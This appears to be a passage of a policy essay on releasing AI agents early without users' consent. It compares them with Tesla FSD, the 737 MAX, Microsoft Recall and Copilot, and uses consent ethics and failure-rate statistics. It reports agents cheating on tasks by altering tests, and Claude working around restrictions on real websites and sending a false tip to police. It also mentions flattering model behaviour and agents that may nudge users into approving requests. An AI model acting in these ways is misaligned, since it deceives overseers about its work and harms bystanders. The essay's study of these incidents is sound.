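Tesla's learning process looks less orderly than the theory of iterative deployment suggests. Reuters interviewed nine former employees who had labelled video from customers' cars to train FSD. Four said managers often started projects in response to news stories or social media posts. Two recalled that each update improved some kinds of driving and made others worse. When that happens, thorough testing of one version does not show that the next is safe. Agent developers face the same problem whenever they replace the model inside an agent.

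### Fatal crashes in the federal records

Since 2021 carmakers have had to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* calculates that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85 per cent of the industry's total. Electrek, a news site that is very critical of Tesla on this subject, accepts that Tesla's cars probably drive the most miles with such systems on.

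Tesla withholds the description of the crash in almost every report as confidential business information. It also withholds the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no descriptions. By mid-October 2026, Electrek had compared the remaining details with local news and identified nine fatal crashes in which nobody had publicly mentioned driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three in November.

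These matches do not establish that the software caused the deaths. In two of the crashes, a Tesla had stopped in a motorway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* notes that FSD is designed to stop the car if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings, so one possible explanation is that the driver had fallen asleep or become ill. The reports don't reveal whether Autopilot or FSD was on. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

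### Is FSD safer than a human driver?

Tesla says its data show that FSD already saves lives. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. For much of 2025, Tesla's leaders claimed that its technology was ten times safer than the average driver, but Tesla later revised its method and reduced the claim to seven times.

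Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing. Tesla counted its own crashes only if they were serious enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, but compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. When a former NHTSA statistician used airbag crashes for both groups, the tenfold figure fell to about threefold. If the same correction applies to the newer claim, the sevenfold figure would fall to slightly more than twofold.

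Tesla's cars are also about four years old on average, while the average US vehicle is almost 13 and lacks many recent safety features. Tesla leaves out any crash that happens more than five seconds after FSD is switched off, although the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismisses the report as "marketing puffery".

Tesla replies that the towing data are the closest match available and that the national average is not its main evidence. It prefers to compare Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually, which removes differences in the cars' age and design. This is a much better comparison, but drivers choose when to use FSD, and research on similar systems shows that drivers often avoid using them in complicated traffic.

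Suppose, with invented numbers, that FSD makes no difference to safety. Every car has one crash per 10 million miles in easy conditions and one per million in difficult conditions. If 95 per cent of the miles driven with FSD are easy, it will have one crash every 6.9 million miles. If 70 per cent of the miles people drive themselves are easy, they will have one every 2.7 million. FSD would look about two and a half times safer only because drivers did more of the difficult driving themselves. Reporting highways and other roads separately, as Tesla does, removes only part of this error, because the same city street is easier to drive at noon than at night in the rain.

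FSD may well be safer than an unaided driver in some conditions, but outsiders can't tell because Tesla keeps the underlying data secret. This weakens the case for testing in public, since Tesla has learned a great deal from billions of miles of use and shared very little of it.

### The 737 MAX: what the airlines asked for

Tesla's driver assistance is at least partly a case of technology push, but the Boeing 737 MAX is a very clear case of demand pull. In 2011 American Airlines, one of Boeing's most important customers, was about to place a large order with Airbus for a more efficient version of the A320. Boeing responded by fitting the 737 with bigger engines instead of designing a new aircraft.

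Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without flight simulator training, which is expensive and takes crews off the schedule. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Pilots could take a short course on a tablet computer instead if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed that the two versions were similar enough.

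The new engines made the MAX handle differently in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted on data from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

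In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing employees had worried as early as 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more training. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, without knowing how powerful the system had become. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

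In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing still kept its assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. MCAS contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight five months later, which killed 346 people in total.

Critics of bundled agents want more customers like airlines, which employ experts, negotiate contracts worth billions and can buy from a competitor. Airlines also suffer badly if an aircraft crashes, so indifference to other people's safety doesn't fully explain why they pressed for cheaper training. They did so because they didn't know what fuller training would have covered. Lion Air considered simulator training in 2017, but Boeing staff talked it out of the idea, according to messages Boeing released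 in 2020.

Customer demand therefore protects safety only when buyers can see the risk. In Boeing's case, it made matters worse because the company had a financial reason to present MCAS as unimportant.

### Testing AI models in days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. For the model o3, some testers had less than a week. The sources blamed competition. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

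OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

The reply is partly right, because a computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. GPT-4's testers needed two months to discover capabilities nobody had known to look for. METR's evaluators said they had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

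Later that month OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, the company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial had liked it. A longer test might not have helped, since the testers had already noticed something wrong. Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, OpenAI gave more weight to what customers wanted than to a warning from its own staff. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases, even when other measurements looked good.

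Practice since then has been uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited access to some of their strongest models in 2026, but those limits do not show how many days developers spend testing an ordinary update to an existing agent.

### What agent developers disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents and records what developers have disclosed about each. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of how the agent itself behaves for only four of the 13 agents that could operate with especially little supervision.

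A developer may test an agent carefully and publish nothing, so these counts are an upper limit on how many agents went untested. Many agents run on models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google built and tested. But those tests cover the model, and the agent may also have a customer's passwords and permission to send email. The model needs to be tested with that access, and a buyer usually can't find out whether anyone has done so.

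The four exceptions were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from large AI companies that already published safety reports on their models. That is a simpler explanation than paying customers leading developers to test more, although two of the four are coding agents, for which demand is strong.

### When the test itself reaches the public

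Delaying a release does not protect the public from every risk. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But according to The Business Times, the police called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

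Anthropic had good reason to connect the tests to the internet, since an agent that behaves well on a copy of a website may behave differently on the real one. Similarly, the machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied worked in the laboratory but failed in the factory. But a realistic test needs protections, such as a filter that stops the agent from submitting forms. Anthropic has now suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders but will make the tests less realistic.

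The incident also complicates the comparison with Tesla. A Tesla owner testing FSD can at least see the car drifting towards a kerb. Anthropic's staff were not watching each action as it happened, and the people who received the false tip did not know they were part of a test.

### Differences that buyers cannot see

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public tracker that includes how often agents cheat on tasks. An agent can cheat, for example, by altering the test for a piece of software instead of repairing the software. Gray Swan ran each model through the same 25 scenarios:

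| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios. Agents may cheat much less often on everyday tasks, and a different set of scenarios might change the ranking. Even so, the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, a difference far too large to come only from chance.

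Users would have trouble telling whether one of these agents had cheated, because it would report success either way. Before the tracker existed, a company choosing between agents could compare price, speed and ability scores. High scores may have misled the company if an agent had earned some of them by cheating. Much like the airlines, the company had good reason to care about a fault it could not see.

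### Push, competition or weak rules?

Technology push alone does not explain thin testing. Airlines had asked for the 737 MAX, and many Tesla owners had paid thousands of dollars for FSD. Push probably makes the problem worse by removing customers who might refuse a faulty product. The airlines could have refused the MAX, but they did not know that they should. A bundled agent has both problems, because its users did not choose it and do not know how well its developer tested it.

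Competition is a better-supported explanation for weaker safety testing. Boeing was trying not to lose a customer to Airbus, and the Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the shorter tests at OpenAI. Four days after that article appeared, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this sort of concession.

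Competition explains Tesla's case less well, because hardly any other carmaker offered private owners anything similar when Tesla began testing FSD on city streets. The pressure seems to have come more from its chief executive, Elon Musk, who had promised investors full autonomy every year for a decade, and such self-imposed deadlines can be as damaging as those set by a competitor.

Weak rules allowed these decisions but did not determine them. US carmakers do not need approval before they sell a driver-assistance system, yet some made systems that kept drivers more involved than Tesla's did. Boeing did need approval, and got it because the FAA relied on incomplete information from the company. No US law required OpenAI to test o3 before releasing it, but OpenAI still tested it briefly.

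In Gray Swan's results, one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as the other, although Google faced the same competitors and regulators with both. The model that cheated more is older and belongs to Google's cheaper range. Some of the difference may come from how much effort Google put into each model, or from what it has learned since the older one.

On this evidence, competition and self-imposed deadlines are the most likely reasons companies cut testing short, and weak rules and poorly informed buyers allow them to. Waiting until users ask for agents would not remove that pressure. A developer might rush even more if eager customers were waiting and a rival was ready to serve them.

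## Whether users and bystanders have agreed

People can reasonably share the risks of an unfinished product if they have agreed to, as volunteers in drug trials do. Their consent is valid only if they know what they are accepting, including the main risks, can refuse without losing something they depend on, and can withdraw later. The consent of owners who paid to test Tesla's driver assistance met some of these requirements, since they knew the software was a test version and could always drive the car themselves. Many people who receive an agent in a software update are never asked whether they want it.

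### New technology as an experiment on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge built to a familiar design is not. He considers releasing an experimental technology to be an experiment on society, whether or not its maker does. In the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), the philosopher John Danaher compares the launch of the iPhone with that of a new cancer drug. The drug would have needed about a decade of trials. The phone's effects on society were also uncertain, but nobody demanded trials of it.

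Van de Poel doesn't think individual informed consent can solve the problem. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect. Even if somebody could, requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, however large the benefits to others. The information people would need may also not exist yet, because some risks are unknown.

He therefore starts from the ethics of medical research and proposes 16 conditions. Four of them replace individual consent: the people in the experiment should know about it, be able to influence how it runs, and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Other conditions protect people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice, for example by requiring extra safeguards for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm.

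An agent that arrives by update usually fails the condition on democratic approval because no elected body has considered it, although general laws still apply. Users also have little influence, since they can usually complain only after the release. The release notes may describe what the agent does but seldom give its error rate. Users can withdraw only if there is an off switch and they can find it. A developer that turns the agent on for everyone at once also breaks van de Poel's condition that an experiment should grow gradually.

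Updates do better on some of the other conditions, because a developer can monitor an agent closely and change or stop it quickly. Van de Poel calls his list a first attempt. Parliaments can't vote on every new version of a word processor, so democratic approval makes more sense for a whole class of product, such as agents that can spend money.

*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the same framework to AI at work, where consent is especially doubtful. The employer decides to use the agent, and an employee who can refuse only by resigning has no real alternative.

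### How strongly defaults affect choices

Most people who have a default-on feature have not said yes or no to it. Columbia Business School describes a meta-analysis in which Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, the upper figure means that about 63 per cent would choose an option when it was the default, and about 37 per cent when the other option was.

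The size of defaults' effect varied a great deal between studies. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. People can end up keeping a default because changing it takes effort, because they never notice that they had a choice, or because they read it as a recommendation, and only in the last case have they made anything like a decision.

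### Firefox: acceptance or inertia?

Mozilla announced plans to add AI to its Firefox browser, and users objected strongly. It then released AI Controls, a set of switches for turning off some or all of the AI features. Enzor-DeMeo reports that in the following months about 1 per cent of users turned off all the AI features and 3 per cent turned off particular ones.

Nearly everyone may have accepted the features, and the people who complained may have been a vocal minority. Users were more likely to turn off features that resembled generative AI than features such as translation, so those who found the switches seem to have used them to keep what they liked.

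The other reading is inertia, since many users may never have opened the settings or heard that the switches existed, and others may have ignored the AI features without turning them off. Enzor-DeMeo himself warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The survey doesn't show which reading is right either, because someone can distrust AI companies and still want a web page translated.

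The average effect in the meta-analysis probably understates the effect of Firefox's default. Many studies of defaults put the question in front of people, for example on a form, whereas Firefox users first had to find out that they had a choice. If the two groups don't overlap, 96 per cent of users left every feature on. An average default effect would suggest that most users accepted the features, because about 86 per cent would still have had every feature on if Mozilla had started with them all off. That is hard to believe, since few people go through a browser's settings turning everything on.

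Mozilla could find out whether users want its AI features by randomly assigning new users to three groups. The first would start with the features on, the second would start with them off, and the third would have to choose on a screen with equally prominent buttons and nothing preselected. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ donation study with this design, in which 82 per cent of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 79 per cent when they had to choose, and 42 per cent when not donating was the default. Most participants were apparently willing to donate, and the 42 per cent figure came from inertia.

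If 90 per cent of Firefox users who had to choose also kept the features, that would be good evidence of acceptance. If only 30 per cent did, most of the users who did not have to choose had never really agreed. Mozilla should also check who is using the features a month later, because some people press any button just to get past a screen. The test is cheap, and any company that adds an agent to existing software could run it.

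### Recall and the value of advance notice

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new range of Windows computers. Recall periodically takes screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen. Security researchers objected that a thief or a malicious program could find a record of almost everything the user had done.

On 7 June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on while setting up the computer. TechRadar's *Windows Recall will no longer be enabled by default* describes this as a reversal of the original plan. Microsoft also added encryption and required users to prove that they were present before searching Recall's screenshots. On 13 June it cancelled the broad preview planned for 18 June and decided to begin with volunteers in its Windows Insider testing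 programme. It released Recall to the general public in April 2025, still off by default.

These changes nearly meet the requirements for valid consent. Users see the choice during set-up, they lose nothing else by refusing, and they can later pause Recall or delete what it has saved. Microsoft also dealt with part of the workplace problem by letting an employer's IT administrator block Recall but not turn it on for an employee.

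Critics succeeded partly because Microsoft announced Recall four weeks before its planned release. If Recall had arrived in an update unannounced, they would have discovered the problem only after millions of computers had started saving screenshots.

### Copilot: an alternative that subscribers could not see

Microsoft, by contrast, added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365, its office software subscription, in Australia on 31 October 2024. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company to court. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

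Microsoft used two emails and a blog post to tell about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that it was adding Copilot to their plans and raising the price. None of these messages mentioned the Classic plans, which kept the old features at the old price without Copilot. To find them, a subscriber had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. If all 2.7 million renewed at the higher price, together they paid Microsoft over A$100 million more a year.

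In a public apology in November, Microsoft (2025) accepted that it "could have been clearer" about the plans without AI. It offered to refund the price difference to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. It also said it had added AI in response to demand, although its emails had not let subscribers compare the two plans.

Microsoft is nevertheless contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft admits the emails and the blog post did not mention Classic. But the company argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to keep changing, so adding Copilot was part of what they had bought. It calls Classic a "retention offer" for customers who were about to leave. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with these arguments, because the emails gave the impression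 that subscribers had only two options. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

A subscription more plausibly covers better versions of what the user bought than a new kind of access to her data. The argument about subscriptions is reasonable for changes like a better spell-checker, for which few users would want to sign a consent form. But if the argument applied to every change, someone who subscribed to a word processor in 2019 would already have agreed to an agent that reads her email.

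A similar dispute began in Britain in 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft first added Copilot at no extra charge and then, at renewal, moved customers to more expensive plans unless they opted out. An annual Personal plan cost £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it. Microsoft had stopped offering the cheaper Classic plans to new customers.

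The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation on 27 July. According to its public case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year.

Both cases concern the same product, so they can't show how common the practice is. Complaints about other software are easy to find. Vargas's *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI* (2026) objects that apps keep offering AI to people who have already dismissed it. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide to turning off AI features by the digital rights group EFF, warns that many AI tools collect data by default on how people use them, so someone who never chose a feature may also be helping to train it.

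### The Dutch smart meters

Democratic approval of a technology has a precedent in the Netherlands. In 2008 the government wanted to put a smart meter in every home. The meter would record electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour, and send the readings to the network operator. Such readings can reveal when people get up, go out and go on holiday. Few households had asked for a meter, but anyone who refused one could have faced a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

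The lower house of parliament approved the plan. The Dutch consumers' association then commissioned a legal study from Tilburg University, which concluded that compulsory meters would probably violate the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. In April 2009 the Senate rejected a compulsory rollout.

Parliament passed a revised law in 2011 that let households refuse the meter, or accept it and have the operator stop reading it remotely. Operators also needed the household's permission to collect detailed readings, except for a few purposes set by law. The large-scale rollout began in 2015, and most households accepted a meter.

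Some people surely accepted the new meter out of inertia, because it was the default. But they at least knew that somebody was coming to replace their meter, and those who refused still had electricity. The right to refuse improved consent without stopping the rollout. The Senate could insist on that right only because the plan needed a vote, whereas a developer can add an agent to office software without one.

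### Permission to act

Consent to an agent has to cover much more than consent to a chatbot. An agent with access to an email account may be able to read years of messages, send new ones and delete old ones. A user who clicks "Allow" once permits thousands of possible actions that nobody has listed, and even the developer can't predict which ones the agent will take.

It is also harder to withdraw, since turning off an agent doesn't bring back a private file that it has already sent to someone.

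Developers often seek users' consent by having the agent ask before it does anything sensitive. This works well if the agent seldom asks, but if it asks often, users get into the habit of clicking "Approve". If an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in every 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every 20 days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, raise the same concern about agents that require users to watch them work on sensitive websites. Like Tesla's drivers, these users can become complacent or distracted. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent might subtly nudge its user towards approving a request.

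Agents should probably ask for approval only before actions that are expensive, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people. For everything else, users could set limits in advance, such as a spending cap or a list of people the agent may write to. Users would then have a few decisions to make instead of hundreds, so they would make them more carefully.

### People nobody asked

Even a perfect approval screen appears only to the user. The shop that receives an agent's order and the person whose private message the agent reads have not agreed to deal with an agent. The Philadelphia police had no say before Claude sent them a false tip during one of Anthropic's tests.

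Microsoft made Recall opt-in, but if one person in a conversation turns it on, it can still save what everyone else writes, whether or not they have agreed. In 2025 the messaging service Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots of its Windows app by default, using a setting designed to protect copyrighted films and music. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's website for Perplexity's users. A large company can redesign its software or sue, but a small shop may not realise that some of its customers are agents.

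Daily life would be impossible if people needed consent from everyone they might affect. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission to use the road, but they need a licence and insurance, must obey speed limits, and have number plates so others can identify them. These rules protect pedestrians, and few comparable rules exist for agents.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that a group with similar interests and exposure to the risk could consent on behalf of people who cannot be identified individually. An association of small shops, for example, might negotiate with agent developers. Van de Poel raises the question of whether the whole group would have to agree. If so, a single member could block a useful technology, but if a majority is enough, the others have not really consented.

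Early release increases the number of bystanders whom agents affect, but waiting until users ask for agents would not secure the bystanders' consent. Someone who asks for a shopping agent can accept its risks for herself but not for the shops it deals with.

### Rules for agents' interfaces

Governments already regulate some parts of user interfaces. Marketing emails in the United States, Britain and the European Union, for instance, must give people a way to unsubscribe. Feng and colleagues suggest treating agents similarly. They examined 22 systems and found six design features that regulators could require:

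- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a mode in which the user must watch the agent handle sensitive information
- rules that users can set for themselves, such as when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that users can inspect and correct
- a display showing whether the agent is confined to a restricted part of the computer, and whether that confinement is still working.

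Developers already provide some of these features because they make agents easier to use. Feng and colleagues still want rules, since a developer might later remove a useful feature for convenience or under market pressure. They would first require the features that developers have little reason to add. For example, many agents display their reasoning, but few show users whether the agent's confinement is working.

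Some of the features could also falsely reassure users. The reasoning an agent displays may not match the process that produced its actions, and a long record can overwhelm its reader. Letting users edit an agent's memory is of little use if they can't find the controls, so Feng and colleagues want regulators to stop developers from hiding them deep in a menu. The same principle would have helped Microsoft's Australian subscribers, who had to start cancelling before they could see the cheaper plan.

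European privacy law was supposed to give people control over how websites track them, but many websites responded with confusing consent banners that people click away without reading. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing how new rules affect users, and asking the organisations that already evaluate AI models to check that the required controls work.

All six features are for the user, so they would do little for bystanders. Feng and colleagues mention other researchers' proposals for agent IDs, which would let a website identify individual agents. The site's owner could then refuse agents, admit them on certain conditions or report one that caused trouble. IDs would help correspondents less, because someone who learns from a label that an agent has read her message can no longer refuse.

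## What developers learn from users who did not ask

Supporters of early release say developers need real users to find the faults that tests miss. How much a developer learns depends on who those users are. People who went looking for an agent can say what they wanted it to do and will notice when it doesn't do it. Many people who receive one in an update never open it, and the developer has to guess why.

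### Why lead users give better answers

Lead users face a need before most of the market does, so they have experience that others don't yet have. Von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, also defines them as people who would benefit a great deal from a solution. This gives them a reason to work on the problem, so they have often tried something already and know where it fell short.

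Most people find it hard to judge a very new product because they have to work out which of their activities it would change, imagine doing those activities differently, and compare the result with the alternatives. Habit makes this harder. Von Hippel cites a 1942 experiment in which people learned a complicated method for measuring out water with jars. On later problems that had a simpler solution, 81 per cent of them still used the complicated method, while nobody who had not learned it did. Someone who has always booked her own flights may likewise see an agent only as a quicker way to fill in the same forms.

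In the mid-1980s, von Hippel and Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing circuit boards. Engineers were fitting more and more components onto each board, so the two researchers used questionnaire responses from 136 users to find firms that were already designing very dense boards and stood to gain from better software. Urban and von Hippel (1986) report that a representative sample of users strongly preferred the product concepts based on lead users' ideas. This was a single test with professional users in one industry, but it suggests that lead users can predict what other people will want.

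An office worker who finds an agent in her email program is rarely a lead user. She can report that a button is confusing, but she is mostly guessing when she says whether she wants an agent.

Lead users are worse than ordinary users at finding some faults because they know too much. A programmer gives precise instructions and gets suspicious when the result looks odd, so developers need ordinary users to learn what the agent does when the instructions are vague and nobody checks the result.

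### How many clean uses show that failures are rare

Agents booked four rides and 500 deliveries in Halloween week. Uber has not published how many of them went wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that none did.

If an agent fails in a share *p* of its uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. An agent with a higher failure rate would complete *n* uses without a failure less than one time in 20. When *n* is large, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety specialists use it when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

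For 500 clean deliveries, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, so the agents might still fail about once in every 170 deliveries. The shortcut is too rough for four rides, but the exact formula gives a bound of 53 per cent. An agent that failed on half its rides would still complete four in a row about one time in 16, so four clean rides are very weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

Many people would want an agent that spends their money to fail less than once in 100,000 uses. To show that, a developer needs about 300,000 uses without a failure, which would take more than 11 years at 500 uses a week. Developers can't learn much about rare failures from an agent that few people use, however many have it installed. They therefore have another reason to turn an agent on by default, since more people will then use it.

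*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die over those miles.

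Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show before release that self-driving cars rarely kill people, and that developers need other methods as well. Customers would cover billions of miles far sooner than a test fleet, as supporters of early release could point out, but the public would bear the risk while the developer found out how large it was. Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles of test driving might be enough to assess rates of crashes and injuries, which are more common than deaths. Similarly, a trial with a few thousand people should reveal most of an agent's everyday mistakes. No practical trial can rule out a very rare disaster, such as an agent deleting all of a company's records, so the developer should restrict what the agent can delete.

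These calculations also assume that somebody notices and reports every failure. If users report only one failure in 100, then 300,000 uses without a complaint are consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000, rather than one in 100,000. Medical researchers have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) explains that researchers who use checklists or actively look for side effects find substantially more than those who wait for reports. Regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

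An agent's uses are not fully independent of one another. If a customer orders the same pizza 300 times, the developer learns much less than it would from 300 different tasks.

### What new-car owners report

J.D. Power's annual surveys of car technology avoid some of these problems by questioning owners after 90 days of ownership, including those who have never tried a feature. Car makers had chosen the features long before the surveys, and many owners got them only because they came with the car.

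The 2026 survey covered 68,084 owners. Of those with a passenger screen, 35 per cent had never tried it and 6 per cent used it on every drive, Auto Remarketing reports. The claim that most owners never use the screen is therefore too strong. The 6 per cent figure is also weaker evidence against the screen than it looks, because only 10 per cent of cars have a front passenger every day, according to J.D. Power's *Customers Favor AI-Based Technologies* (2024).

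Hands-free driver assistance satisfied owners less than the simpler kind. Faults are unlikely to explain this, since the hands-free kind had slightly fewer problems (13.8 per 100 vehicles, compared with 14.3). J.D. Power suggested in 2024 that hands-free driving did not solve a problem that owners knew they had, but owners in that year's survey rated it slightly more useful than the simpler kind (7.98 out of 10, compared with 7.61). The ranking may depend on whether owners rate usefulness or overall experience.

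Car owners like many features they probably never requested. Insurance Journal's *Car Makers Like Some Tech Features More Than Car Buyers Do* (2021) reports that owners were very satisfied with one-pedal driving, which lets the driver of an electric car slow down by easing off the accelerator. It had only 8 problems per 100 vehicles. Owners also gave high scores to a rear-view mirror that shows a camera image, and 62 per cent of those with a camera that shows the ground around the car said they would definitely want one again. These features help with something drivers already do on most trips and take little effort to learn.

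### Whether car makers act on the feedback

Surveys have found for more than a decade that many car owners leave features unused. *Consumers on Apple CarPlay and Android Auto* (Korosec, 2015) reports that for 16 of the 33 features J.D. Power measured that year, at least 20 per cent of owners had never used the feature. In J.D. Power's 2021 survey, more than a third of the advanced technologies had been used by fewer than half of owners. The surveys covered different features and reported different thresholds, so they don't show whether the problem has grown.

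Gesture controls, which let a driver change the volume by moving a hand in the air, had 41 problems per 100 vehicles in 2021 and the lowest satisfaction score of any technology for the second year running. In 2024 they had 43.4. In 2025 biometric authentication, such as fingerprint readers, had the most problems of any technology, at 29.2 per 100 vehicles, while "touchless or hidden controls" had 19.6 (J.D. Power, 2025). Car makers may have improved or removed gesture controls, or J.D. Power may have put them in a new category.

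Passenger screens suggest that car makers are slow to give up on a feature. In 2024, J.D. Power reported that car makers were fitting more of these screens even though owners considered them unnecessary. The screens were still among the most problematic features in the 2026 survey. But cars take years to design, so car makers probably decided to include some of those screens before they saw the 2024 results.

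Car makers seem better at repairing the features they keep. In 2025, problems with smart climate control fell by 6.3 per 100 vehicles. J.D. Power called the feature a "much-needed workaround" for heating controls that car makers had moved into touchscreen menus, so one new feature was partly making up for another. J.D. Power (2026) reports that new cars improved in nine of ten quality categories, with driving assistance among the most improved, but that problems with entertainment and navigation systems increased. It also lists touchscreens among the greatest sources of driver distraction. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, has addressed this concern with rules on physical controls.

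Drivers often can't tell that software updates have improved their cars, even though updates should make it easier to respond to complaints. In J.D. Power's *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026), 40 per cent of owners of three-year-old cars said they had received an update in the past year. Of these, 27 per cent thought it had improved the car and 58 per cent noticed no difference. Some of the updates may have fixed faults that owners had never experienced.

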